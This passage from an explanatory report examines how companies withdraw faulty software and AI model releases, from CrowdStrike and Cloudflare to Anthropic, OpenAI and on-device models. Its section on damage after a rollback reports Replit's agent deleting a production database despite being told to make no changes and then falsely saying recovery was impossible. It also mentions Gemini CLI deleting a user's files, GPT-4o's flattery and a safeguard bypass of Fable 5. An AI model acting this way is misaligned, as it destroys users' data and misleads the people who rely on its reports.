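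Delta had to reset 40,000 servers, according to its chief executive, Ed Bastian (Skift, 2024). At Grant Thornton's 20 minutes per server, that is about 13,300 hours of work. A team of 500 technicians would have needed nearly 27 hours each, and Delta's disruption lasted several times as long.

Delta says the backlog in its crew-tracking system later fell by 75 per cent in 36 hours. Delta's *July 2024 Operation* (2024) describes far fewer cancellations and delays by Tuesday 23 July, four days after the crash.

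Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. United cancelled nearly 1,500, and both United and American recovered sooner than Delta (Fortune, 2024). According to a company filing, Delta expected to lose $380 million in revenue, mostly through refunds and compensation, and to spend another $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews (Fortune, 2024).

Delta and CrowdStrike disagree about how much help the airline received. Delta's lawyer, David Boies, said that for the first 65 hours CrowdStrike had only referred Delta to a public website with instructions for restarting each machine by hand. CrowdStrike said Delta had not accepted its offer of on-site help. It is unclear from either account why Delta took longer to recover than its competitors, but the airlines were recovering from the same faulty file, so the reason was probably in Delta's own systems or in how it carried out the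 recovery.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the recovery of hospitals more systematically in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, using scans that repeatedly checked whether hospitals' internet-facing systems were responding. They had already been running these scans to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare the day of the crash with the two weeks before and after it. The scans detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with data, or 34 per cent.

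The team found 1,098 disrupted services and classed 239 of them as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. The study reports that 321 services, or 58.1 per cent, were back within 6 hours, and 43, or 7.8 per cent, were out for more than 48 hours. Those percentages imply a total of about 550, so they seem to cover only about half of the disrupted services.

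These times probably make the recovery look faster than it was for a nurse with a broken PC. The scans could detect systems connected to the public internet, which are mostly servers, but not the computers on the wards. A hospital would normally repair a server used by hundreds of people before a single PC. The study also covers only hospitals that use Epic, a widely used system for patient records. A service that stopped responding to the scans may still have worked inside the hospital.

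Staff also had to catch up on recording work they had done without computers. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, switched to paper records when 45,000 of its computers crashed. After the outage, it had to rush to update its electronic records, according to Healthcare Brew.

### CrowdStrike's recovery and OpenAI's

CrowdStrike stopped its faulty release much sooner than OpenAI stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o. The table shows both times, measured from the start of each release.

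| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company begins to undo the release | Within 78 minutes | After about four days |
| Company has restored the old version on its own servers | After 78 minutes | After about five days |
| Users' copies work again | Many within hours, some after more than ten days | After about five days |

OpenAI's users had the faulty version for longer than many of CrowdStrike's customers did, mostly because excessive agreeableness is harder to notice than a crash. The CrowdStrike fault was also more severe, because people could still use ChatGPT while it was too agreeable but could not use a crashed PC.

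CrowdStrike decided to act sooner than OpenAI did, but its fix took longer to reach everyone. Every ChatGPT user had the old model back about a day after OpenAI decided to restore it, while each crashed computer still had to download the corrected file or be repaired by someone with the right key or password.

The location of the copies explains only part of this difference. CrowdStrike's faulty file also stopped computers before they could download the correction. If it had only made the program miss one kind of attack, the computers would have kept running, and most would probably have downloaded the correction automatically within hours. In a hosted service, the systems that load a model onto a server normally run separately from the model, so engineers can replace even a version that doesn't work at all.

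## Where central reversal is slow, blunt or too late

A provider can replace a hosted model without changing anything on users' devices, but recovery can still be slow. In 2025 Anthropic took two weeks to finish correcting one fault in the service that runs its models. In 2021 Facebook had to send engineers to its data centres because they could no longer reach the servers over the network.

### Three faults in Anthropic's service

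Three overlapping faults made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025 (dates from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). All three were in the software around the models, so there were no faulty weights to replace.

| Fault | Began | Remedy | Remedy in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Corrected routing rules | 16 September on Anthropic's platform and Google's Vertex AI, 18 September on Amazon Bedrock |
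| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Rollback | 2 September |
| The software sometimes dropped the most likely next word | 25 or 26 August | Rollback, one model at a time | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3, later for Sonnet 4 |

The stray characters were the easiest to deal with. A wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. A few people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors. Anthropic found the wrong setting and rolled it back on 2 September. Anthropic does not explain why its two Opus models had recovered five days earlier.

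The routing fault took much longer. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that would accept very long inputs, and on 5 August some ordinary requests began going to them by mistake. At first, only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, which unintentionally increased the share. It reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users were affected more severely because the router tended to send their follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

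Undoing the change of 29 August would probably have reduced the errors but not ended them, because the original fault was more than three weeks older. Anthropic corrected the routing rules instead of reverting the change. The rollout began on 4 September and took 12 days on Anthropic's own platform and on Vertex AI, Google's AI service for businesses. It took 14 days on Bedrock, the equivalent service from AWS.

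Anthropic does not say why this took so long. One reason may be that the fault was much rarer on the partners' services, where it affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004 per cent of requests on Vertex AI. That wouldn't explain the delay on Anthropic's own platform.

The third fault came from a change to how Claude chooses words. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the serving software picks one at random from the likelier ones. When Claude runs on Google's TPU chips, many chips share this calculation, and the software used a shortcut to find the most probable words across all of them. Under certain conditions the shortcut gave completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until August, when Anthropic removed it because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

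Anthropic first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 eight days later, after users reported problems that looked similar. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they eventually reverted that model as a precaution.

With hindsight, Anthropic could have reverted all three models on 4 September, but the fault was very hard to diagnose. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic later replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which made the models slightly less efficient to run.

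### Several kinds of chip, several sellers

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimisations, so a change that works on one can fail on another. Engineers therefore have to check every change to the serving software on all three, including fixes for faults.

Resellers add to the work of reversing a release because they have their own systems for directing customers' requests. A single reseller can also have several routes to the same model. AWS (2026), for example, reports that it offered Claude Fable 5 both through Bedrock, which keeps customers' data on AWS's infrastructure, and through a separate platform that Anthropic operates. Bedrock had two endpoints, the addresses to which customers' programs send requests. Customers also had to change a data-sharing setting before they could use the model.

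Suppose a provider offers four models on three kinds of chip through three companies, which makes up to 36 combinations. If engineers need two hours to check a fix on each, checking all 36 takes 72 hours of work. With one kind of chip and one company, it would take eight hours. Teams can work in parallel, but the provider may not control when the companies install the fix.

Using different servers and software can also limit how many customers a fault affects. The stray characters and dropped words affected only Anthropic's own service, where the faulty changes were on TPU servers, so customers who used Claude through AWS or Google's cloud had neither problem. If every customer had used the same servers and software, the faults would have needed correcting in fewer places but would have affected more people.

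The faults were harder to diagnose because users on different platforms had different symptoms at different rates, and their reports did not point to any one cause. Anthropic had also made several changes within a few days, so it was not obvious which one to revert.

### Switching off Fable 5 for everyone

A provider can act much faster when it only has to turn a model off. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. The directive required it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. This applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

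Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Claude Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available, so customers could switch to those.

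Anthropic could not switch the models off everywhere by itself, because AWS had to act too. At 9:26 p.m., about four hours after the directive arrived, AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves a copy of the notice, which does not give the time the last Bedrock customer lost access.

The order divided people by citizenship, which Anthropic did not know. A provider normally knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Blocking every connection from abroad would have shut out travelling Americans and left foreign residents of the United States with access. Business customers are even harder to sort by citizenship, because one company's account may serve thousands of people whom the provider can't identify.

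In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig recommends that AI companies consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. Such checks would make a future restriction more precise, but the provider would have to collect identity documents from its users in case one was ordered. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5.

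Admitting a short list of approved customers is much easier than excluding everyone of a certain nationality. On 26 June the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic restored their access while Fable 5 was still off for everyone. Mythos 5 had only ever been available to a small number of trusted partners, so Anthropic already knew who they were.

Anthropic also needed the government's agreement before it could turn Fable 5 back on. The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. In its tests, several less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new safety filter and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

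The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible".

Fable 5 returned unevenly on Bedrock. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's models, tested the service at 2:50 a.m. Eastern Time on 1 July (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). One route through AWS's American data centres already worked. A second route, which could send requests to data centres around the world, gave errors, and one of Bedrock's two endpoints responded as if the model did not exist. Some AWS customers could therefore use Fable 5 more than nine hours before *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported its return, while others still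 had to wait or change their programs.

The restored service also used the same model, but the new filter was more likely to block harmless requests, especially in routine programming. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advised customers of Vercel, another company that offers access to the model, to name one or more substitute models in their programs. If Fable 5 refused a request, Vercel's system would try the substitutes in order.

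### A bad file on Cloudflare's servers

A bad file can crash machines in a data centre, much as one crashed the PCs of CrowdStrike's customers. Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of many websites, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or an automated program. A file lists the traits, or features, that the model uses. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a change to a database's permissions on 18 November 2025 filled this file with duplicate entries. The software that handled web traffic had a limit of 200 features and crashed when the file exceeded it.

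Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because bot operators change their methods quickly. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so some files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time.

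Customers saw the first errors at 11:28 UTC. By 13:37 engineers were confident that the file had triggered them and were working to restore an earlier version. At 14:24 they stopped the system from making new files and confirmed that the earlier version worked. By 14:30 they had sent it to the whole network, and most services were running again.

Cloudflare's engineers spent nearly three hours investigating and testing before they distributed the good file, which took about six minutes. They also had to stop the automatic system, which could otherwise have replaced the good file with another bad one within five minutes. They then had to force the traffic software to restart, and some other services needed restarting too. Cloudflare was not fully back to normal until 17:06.

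Before engineers found the cause, they had returned two internal services to an earlier version of the traffic software. This helped, but the earlier version could not process the same file correctly either. It gave every visitor a score of zero instead of crashing, so websites that used the score to block automated programs turned away real people. Restoring an old program may not help much if the fault is in the data it reads.

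Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel during the outage because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had failed. After engineers restored the old file, so many people tried to log in at once that the panel became unreliable again for almost an hour.

Despite these problems, Cloudflare recovered in hours, while some of CrowdStrike's customers needed days. Cloudflare's engineers could still send a file to the crashed servers and restart the software remotely. The company has since planned stricter checks on the files it generates itself and more "kill switches", which would let staff turn off one feature across the network.

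### Locked out of Facebook's data centres

On 4 October 2021 Facebook's engineers lost the ability to reach their servers remotely. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to measure the spare capacity of the network linking the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them instead. A program that should have stopped it failed because of a bug, according to Facebook (2021).

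A second failure followed automatically. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that translate its web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. If these servers lose contact with the main data centres, they stop advertising their location to the rest of the internet, because losing contact normally means their own connection is faulty. This time every site lost contact at once, so all the servers stopped advertising their location and nobody could find them, although they were still working.

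Facebook's engineers could not connect to the data centres because both their usual network connection and a separate one for emergencies were down. The loss of the address servers also broke many of the tools they would have used to investigate. So the company sent people to the data centres, where strict security delayed them. The hardware there is also deliberately hard to modify, even for someone with physical access.

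The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and ended that evening, according to Communications of the ACM. Part of the delay came after the network was back. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have overloaded the electrical systems or caused new crashes, so engineers brought services back gradually. They had practised this in drills that took a whole data centre or region offline, but had never simulated the loss of the entire network.

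Facebook's engineers had far fewer places to visit than CrowdStrike's customers, and once they had reconnected the data centres, they could restart the services centrally. But for several hours before that, they could not send commands to their own servers. A company that hosts an AI model could lose control of it in the same way, even if the old weights were on the right machines and ready to load.

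A second way in reduces this risk only if it does not fail together with the first. Making access easier for staff could also make it easier for intruders. Facebook decided that its strict security was worth an occasional slow recovery. AI companies have a similar reason to accept that tradeoff, since the controls that slow down engineers also help protect valuable model weights from theft.

### Damage that remains after a rollback

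Even an instant rollback leaves in place whatever damage the faulty version has done, and repairing that is a separate job.

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds software from customers' instructions, deleted the production database that held live data for a customer's project. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to make no changes for the time being. Restoring an older version of the model behind the agent would not have recovered the data.

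When Lemkin asked whether he could undo the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post reproduced in the AI Incident Database. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had made up its answer or did not know what recovery options it had.

The rollback that saved Lemkin's data was a Replit feature that returns a customer's project to an earlier state. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, it covers code, database changes and the agent's conversation with the user. Restoring all of this is useful after a serious accident, but the customer also loses any good work done since the chosen point.

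A backup works in much the same way. Suppose a shop copies its database every midnight and an agent deletes the records at 3 p.m. The shop can restore the midnight copy, but 15 hours of orders will be missing. Hourly copies would limit the loss to an hour's orders. The copies also need to be stored where the agent can't delete them. If Replit's agent really had been able to destroy every version, Lemkin might have had nothing to restore.

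Backups are less useful when the damage is mixed with legitimate work. Suppose an agent wrongly changes 400 customers' addresses on a day when staff correctly update 2,000 others. Restoring the previous night's copy would reverse all 2,400 changes. An action log records each change, who or what made it, and the old value. With one, an engineer could reverse only the agent's 400 changes.

The log should record which version of the model was in use, so that the company can find everything a faulty release did. It should be kept separate from the agent's memory. On Replit, for example, a rollback also removes later parts of the conversation, which may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

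Most programming teams keep a similar record, using software that stores every change to their code and can reverse one without touching the rest. Reversing a change gets harder as other people build on the faulty code. If an agent adds a badly designed payment function on Monday and colleagues connect five other programs to it by Friday, removing the function will break all five. The team may have to correct the function instead, which is another kind of roll forward.

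Limiting what an agent can reach makes some of this work unnecessary. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating customers' development databases from those holding live data. Replit also improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. An agent confined to a development database can still delete it, but that shouldn't affect customers of the finished product.

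Such controls do not cover every product. A few days after Lemkin's accident, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user, Anurag Gupta, according to an essay by Vanlightly. Gemini CLI is an agent that works on files on the user's own computer. Google could have replaced the model on its servers, but that would not have restored Gupta's files.

The company can't undo a sent email or a completed payment by restoring an old value. It has to do something new, such as send a correction or ask for a refund, and it can at least use the action log to find out whom to contact.

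Advice is the hardest case to reverse, because the provider may have a record of it but usually doesn't know what the person did afterwards. If a chatbot wrongly advised a patient to stop taking a medicine, restoring the previous model would change later answers, but someone would still need to tell the patient that the earlier one was wrong.

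## How a broken device can recover without a visit

CrowdStrike's customers had to visit many of their computers because Windows crashed before it could download the corrected file. A device can recover without a visit if it holds a spare copy of the old software, or if a small separate system on it can still start and fetch a fix. A maker can also build in a remote switch that turns off new code, but the device must be running to receive the instruction.

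### Two copies of the system software

Some devices have two storage areas for system software, called A/B slots. The device runs from one slot and uses the other for the next update. Suppose a shop's payment terminal is running version 6 from slot A when its maker releases version 7. A typical update goes like this:

1. The terminal writes version 7 to slot B while version 6 keeps running.
2. The terminal restarts, and a small start-up program outside both slots loads version 7.
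3. Version 7 runs a health check, for example by connecting to the payment network.
4. If the check succeeds, the terminal stays on slot B.
5. If the check has not succeeded after, say, three starts, the start-up program goes back to slot A.

A power cut during the first step does no harm, because version 6 is still complete in slot A. A freeze is harder to recover from, because a frozen terminal never reaches its second start. Many devices therefore have a watchdog, a timer that restarts the device unless the software keeps resetting it. A set-top box with a watchdog could restart after freezing during an overnight update, without anyone unplugging it.

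Slots protect only the software inside them. Both versions usually share a third area for settings, data and downloaded content, and a bad file there can crash version 6 as well as version 7. Two copies of Windows would not have helped CrowdStrike's customers if both had loaded the same faulty file. Going back to version 6 also fails if version 7 has already converted the shared data into a format version 6 can't read.

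### Keeping a spare model

The same method works for an AI model on a device. *Edge AI Models*, a guide from Mender, which makes software for updating devices, describes a voice assistant that runs on a small Nvidia computer. One model turns speech into text, a language model writes the reply, and a third model reads it aloud.

The assistant always loads its models from a folder named "current". A new model first goes into a "staging" folder, where the update program checks the file. The program then copies the existing model to a "backup" folder, stops the assistant, swaps in the new model and starts the assistant again. If the assistant doesn't restart, the program restores the backup.

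Keeping a spare copy doubles the storage needed. The assistant's speech recogniser takes up about 140 MB, its language model up to 375 MB and its voice about 60 MB, for a total of up to about 575 MB. Two sets need up to about 1,150 MB, plus up to 375 MB more while a new language model waits in the staging folder. This computer has room for that, but a device with an 8 GB model would need 16 GB for two copies, which many cheap devices don't have.

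*Practical Considerations for Failure Resilient ML Systems at the Edge* points out that designs for recovering from failures often assume a backup model is available even when the device has no room for one. Some researchers save space by using a smaller version of the same model as the backup, but the smaller version is usually less accurate.

Noticing a failure can take much longer than recovering from it. Gudipaty and colleagues tested small computers linked by Wi-Fi, each of which sent a signal every 50 milliseconds to show that it was working. Detecting that a computer had stopped responding, which is about the easiest fault to detect, took 1.5 seconds on average because the system had to rule out a brief network problem. Switching to a backup model already loaded on another computer took about 3 milliseconds.

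### Health checks and bad answers

A model that gives bad answers can easily pass a health check. In Mender's example, the update program checks that the language model's file is at least 100 MB, which catches a download that stopped early. After installing the file, it checks up to five times, at two-second intervals, whether the program that runs the model is working. This should catch a model that is too big for the available memory, but not one that gives customers the wrong opening hours, because that model loads and responds normally.

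The update program checks the assistant's system prompt even less strictly. It confirms only that the file exists, has the right format and contains some text, so it would accept a prompt that told the assistant to insult customers.

Developers can also test the model's answers. For example, the update program could ask the new model 50 questions and restore the old one if it gets more than five wrong. That would catch a badly damaged model, but not one that is too agreeable or makes mistakes in a language the questions don't cover. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o had looked good in the company's own tests, and a kiosk can't test a model nearly as thoroughly in the few minutes after an update.

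When people report bad answers later, the maker can still tell devices to restore their backup, but the backup may have the same fault. Suppose nobody notices a fault in version 7 of a model, and version 8 has it too. Installing version 8 replaces the backup of version 6 with version 7, so the device has to download version 6 again.

A device can quickly lose the last good version of a component that changes often. The assistant's prompt may change every week, so the device could lose a good prompt within two weeks. The prompt is easy to send again because the file is only about 5 KB.

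Keeping separate backups also allows combinations nobody has tested. If a device returns to an older operating system but keeps its newer model, the older system may be unable to load the model. Mender's server can withhold a component from a device that lacks the versions the component depends on, if the developers have recorded those dependencies.

### Switching off one change remotely

A maker doesn't need a complete second copy of the software if it can turn off the faulty part. Microsoft does this in Windows with Known Issue Rollback, which is a kind of feature flag:

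1. When programmers change a piece of Windows code, they leave the old code in place beside the new code.
2. A setting on each PC determines which of the two runs. At first, the new code does.
3. If the change causes trouble, Microsoft publishes a new setting through Windows Update.
4. PCs that get their updates directly from Microsoft download the setting within 24 hours and go back to the old code, usually after a restart.

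Microsoft can turn off a faulty fix in a Windows update and leave the rest of the update in place, so the PC keeps its security fixes. *Known Issue Rollback* (Vernon, 2021) reports that Microsoft could turn off about 80 per cent of the fixes in recent versions of Windows 10 this way.

Vernon, who works at Microsoft, gives the example of an optional Windows update that stopped some games from running in April 2020 because add-ons that players had bought no longer appeared to have a licence. On 27 April, when just over 110,000 devices had the update, Microsoft's staff noticed about a dozen complaints on social media. Two days later, 170,000 devices had it, and engineers had found the faulty change.

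They decided to reverse it at 7:40 p.m. Pacific time on 29 April and had begun sending out the setting by 10 p.m. The setting had reached 145 million devices by 6 p.m. the next day and 236 million by 3 May. This was about as fast as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, even though the copies were on other people's PCs.

But most of those PCs had nothing to repair. On 29 April, 170,000 devices had the update, less than 0.1% of the 236 million that eventually received the setting. The figures show how quickly Microsoft can send a small setting to working PCs, and how useful it is to do so before most people have installed the faulty update.

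Known Issue Rollback can't help a PC that is unable to start or connect to Windows Update. If an organisation manages its PCs, an administrator has to download a policy file and apply it to them, and different versions of Windows often need different files, according to Microsoft's *Known Issue Rollback*.

The feature covers only Microsoft's own changes to Windows, so it could not have turned off CrowdStrike's file. It also excludes security fixes, because undoing one would bring back the weakness it fixed.

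A remote switch can change a prompt or a filter on a device with almost no extra storage, because two versions of a few lines of code take up little space. Using a switch to change the model doubles the space needed for its weights, because the device has to store both versions.

### Quick machine recovery

A PC that can't start Windows may still be able to start something smaller. Windows PCs have a recovery environment, a small separate system for repairs. Microsoft announced in November 2024 that this system would be able to fetch repairs over the internet, as a response to the CrowdStrike crash, according to IT-Administrator's *Quick Machine Recovery für Windows Server 2025* (2026). The feature, called quick machine recovery, later became part of Windows 11, and Microsoft extended it to Windows Server 2025 in October 2026. It works in these steps:

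1. Windows fails to start twice in a row, and the PC starts the recovery environment.
2. The recovery environment connects to a network.
3. It searches Windows Update for a fix.
4. If it finds one, it installs the fix and restarts the PC.
5. If Windows still can't start, the process begins again.

Microsoft has to create the fix first. Its staff study crash data from the affected PCs, find the cause, and then build and test a repair (Ameser, 2025, *Get started with quick machine recovery in Windows*). A PC that crashes early in an outage will probably search for a fix before one is available.

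By default, the PC searches for a fix only once and then shows the user other repair options. This is a weakness because the fix may not have been published yet. An administrator can set the PC to keep searching, and Ameser recommends every 30 minutes for up to 72 hours. If Microsoft publishes a fix five hours after an outage begins, a PC on that schedule will find it within 30 minutes, while one that searched only once, a few minutes after crashing, may be waiting for someone to restart it.

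### Who has it switched on

Quick machine recovery is on by default on Windows Home PCs and on Pro PCs that no organisation manages. It is off by default on Windows Server 2025 and, according to Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery*, on Enterprise and Education editions and managed Pro PCs. CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, so the feature would probably have been off on most of the computers that crashed in 2024 unless an administrator had turned it on.

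Administrators could not always turn on the recovery feature easily. In early 2026, some of its settings in Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing an organisation's devices, did not take effect. Microsoft expected to fix this in March, and administrators could also run a command on each PC.

In November 2026 Microsoft let administrators control recovery fixes through the same Intune policy as ordinary Windows updates. Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives admins one policy to manage Windows patches and fixes* (2026) reports that an administrator must approve each fix by default, although the organisation can choose automatic approval. Under the default, PCs that fail overnight don't get the fix until someone approves it.

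The same release added a report that lists PCs that have failed to start and shows whether they have recovered. It updates every four hours, which is slow in an emergency but much better than walking round a hospital with sticky notes, as ECU Health's staff had to do in 2024.

### Network and encryption limits

The recovery environment can use a network cable or a Wi-Fi network with a shared password. Many offices instead use a standard called 802.1X, which identifies each person or device separately. IT-Administrator reports that quick machine recovery does not support 802.1X, so a laptop that normally uses such a network would need a cable or different Wi-Fi.

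Administrators can store a Wi-Fi name and password in advance. Since October 2026, the recovery environment has also been able to reuse Wi-Fi details already on the PC, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11's latest Patch Tuesday update lands on October 13* (2026). This should help people at home, who may not have a cable nearby.

Quick machine recovery can work on a PC whose drive is encrypted with BitLocker, which delayed many repairs in 2024. When Patch My PC, a company that sells update software, tried the feature's test mode on such a PC, the recovery environment could read the drive without the recovery key.

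The recovery environment could access the drive because nothing about the way the PC started had changed. Microsoft explains that the PC compares a digital fingerprint of the recovery environment with one it already trusts, and unlocks the drive automatically if they match. Otherwise, the recovery environment can't access the drive to repair Windows.

Repairing the PC by hand from the same recovery environment is harder because the technician needs the recovery key. According to Neowin's *Microsoft explains how a key Windows feature can lead to theft*, opening a command window there locks the drive again to stop an intruder from reading the owner's files. An automatic repair can therefore work even when nobody can find the key.

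### No known use in a real outage

Microsoft advertises quick machine recovery as a way to restore PCs around the world without manual work by IT staff. There seems to be no public account of the feature doing this in a real outage. Test mode shows that a PC can find and install a practice fix, but not how quickly Microsoft could produce a real one or how many PCs could connect.

In January 2026, some PCs stopped starting after a Windows security update. Microsoft said they needed manual recovery, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft suspects some PCs might not boot after Windows 11 January 2026* (2026), so quick machine recovery apparently did not repair them. One reason may be that few PCs had the fault. Microsoft had received only a limited number of reports, and its *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* describes the feature as a response to a "known, widespread issue". The error also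 meant Windows couldn't read the drive it starts from, which may be hard to correct with a download.

The affected PCs had earlier failed to install the December 2025 update, and rolling back that attempt left them in what Microsoft called an "improper state". Installing another update in that state could stop them from starting. Microsoft worked on a partial fix to protect other PCs, but the fix would not repair those that already couldn't start, according to PC Gamer's *Windows 11 appears to have a boot failure bug* (2026).

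The recovery environment can break too. Patch My PC's *Wouldn’t it be nice if we finally had real controls* mentions an October update that stopped keyboards and mice from working in the recovery environment on many PCs. An automatic repair doesn't require a keyboard or mouse, but if the PC's first search finds no fix, the user normally has to choose what to do next.

Microsoft has added other ways to recover when there is no specific fix. Point-in-time restore returns a PC's software, settings and local files to an earlier snapshot stored on its disk, so the user loses any later work that exists only on that PC. Cloud Rebuild, which Microsoft began to release in late 2026, downloads and reinstalls Windows even if the PC can't start. It doesn't need a USB stick, but someone has to choose it from a menu, and it can erase apps and files, according to Playtech's *Windows 11 primește o schimbare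 mult așteptată în meniul de click dreapta*.

### Why a device may refuse the old version

Attackers can also exploit old software through a downgrade attack, in which they make a device run an older version that still has a known weakness. *BitUnlocker*, a tool for getting at data on encrypted Windows 11 drives, exploits a flaw in the recovery environment that Microsoft fixed in July 2025. It still works on PCs with the fix because it uses a downgrade attack, according to *New “BitUnlocker” attack targeting BitLocker encryption on Windows 11 discovered*.

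Makers digitally sign their software so that a device can reject forgeries. But an old version's signature usually stays valid after a newer version comes out, so a thief with a stolen device can try to load an old, genuine version.

Anti-rollback protection uses a minimum version number, which the device stores where ordinary software can't lower it. The device rejects any version below the minimum, even if its signature is valid. It raises the minimum after it accepts a newer version.

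The check that stops a thief from installing an old version also stops the maker from returning to one after a bad release. Suppose the minimum version the device accepts is 7, version 7 is faulty and version 6 worked well. The device will refuse version 6, so the maker has to reissue its content as version 8, with a new signature, and send it out as an update. CrowdStrike did something similar when it gave its earlier content a later timestamp.

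Reissuing the old content under a new number may not be enough. If version 7 also closed a security hole, an exact copy of version 6 would reopen it. The maker has to add the security fix to version 6, test the combination and release that as version 8. This is a roll forward, and a hurried one carries the risks that led Google's engineers to prefer rollbacks.

Anti-rollback protection can also prevent a device from using its A/B slots to recover. If the device raises its minimum allowed version to 7 as soon as version 7 starts, it can no longer return to version 6 in the other slot. It should wait until version 7 has passed its health check. Even then, once it raises the minimum, it can't use the old slot to recover from a fault found a week later.

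A maker can keep more of its ability to roll back by giving each release a security number, separate from its version number, and raising it only when a release closes a serious hole. If versions 5, 6 and 7 all have security number 3, the device can move freely among them. If version 8 closes a serious hole and has security number 4, a device that has accepted it refuses the older versions, which still have the hole.

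### Matching the remedy to the fault

The table shows what each mechanism can do about three kinds of fault.

| | Device cannot start | Application crashes | Wrong behaviour without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B slots | Return to the old slot automatically, unless the fault is in shared data | Help only if the health check covers that application | Help only if someone notices and the old version is still there |
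| Known Issue Rollback | No help | Turns off the change if it is in Windows and isn't a security fix | The same, once someone notices |
| Quick machine recovery | Installs a fix if Microsoft has one and the PC can connect | No help, because Windows still starts | No help |
| Anti-rollback protection | May block the old version | May block the old version | May block the old version |

If the device still works, the maker can also send a corrected version through the normal update channel. This is often the simplest remedy for a crashing application or a model that gives bad answers, although it takes longer if the maker has to write and test a new version.

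A design change can limit a fault to a single application instead of letting it stop the whole device. According to Microsoft's *Windows news you can use* (2026), a system that lets security companies monitor Windows 11 from outside the kernel became generally available in November 2026. If a security program ran entirely outside the kernel, a fault like CrowdStrike's would probably crash that program and leave Windows running. The PC could then download the corrected file in the usual way, but the program might not protect it until then.

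## Models that run on phones, PCs and browsers

How hard it is to withdraw a model that runs on a user's device depends largely on how it was delivered. It can come as part of the operating system, inside an app, or as a separate file that the browser or operating system downloads in the background.

| | Part of the operating system | Inside an app | Separate download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Apple's language model on iPhones | A translation app with its own model | Gemini Nano in Google's Chrome browser |
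| Who can replace the model | The maker of the system | The app's developer | The maker of the browser or system |
| What the user must do | Install a system update | Install an app update, or leave automatic updates on | Usually just go online and restart the browser |
| Way back to the old model | Apple describes none | The developer has to release it again | Google describes none |

### Apple's model comes with iOS

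Apple's on-device language model is part of the operating system, and other companies' apps can use it. A phone gets a new version of the model only when its owner installs an iOS update that contains one. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists two such updates in 2026, iOS 26.4 and iOS 27.

After an update, developers can't easily compare the new model with the old one, let alone switch back. In *Updating prompts for new model versions*, Apple tells them to record the old model's answers beforehand, because it includes the older model only in its beta programme for unreleased software. In *Introduction to Apple's FoundationModels*, the app developer natashatherobot found no way to request a specific release of the model, whereas customers of hosted models can request dated snapshots. Apple also describes no way for the phone's owner to restore the old model, so it would presumably have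 to send that model out again in another iOS update.

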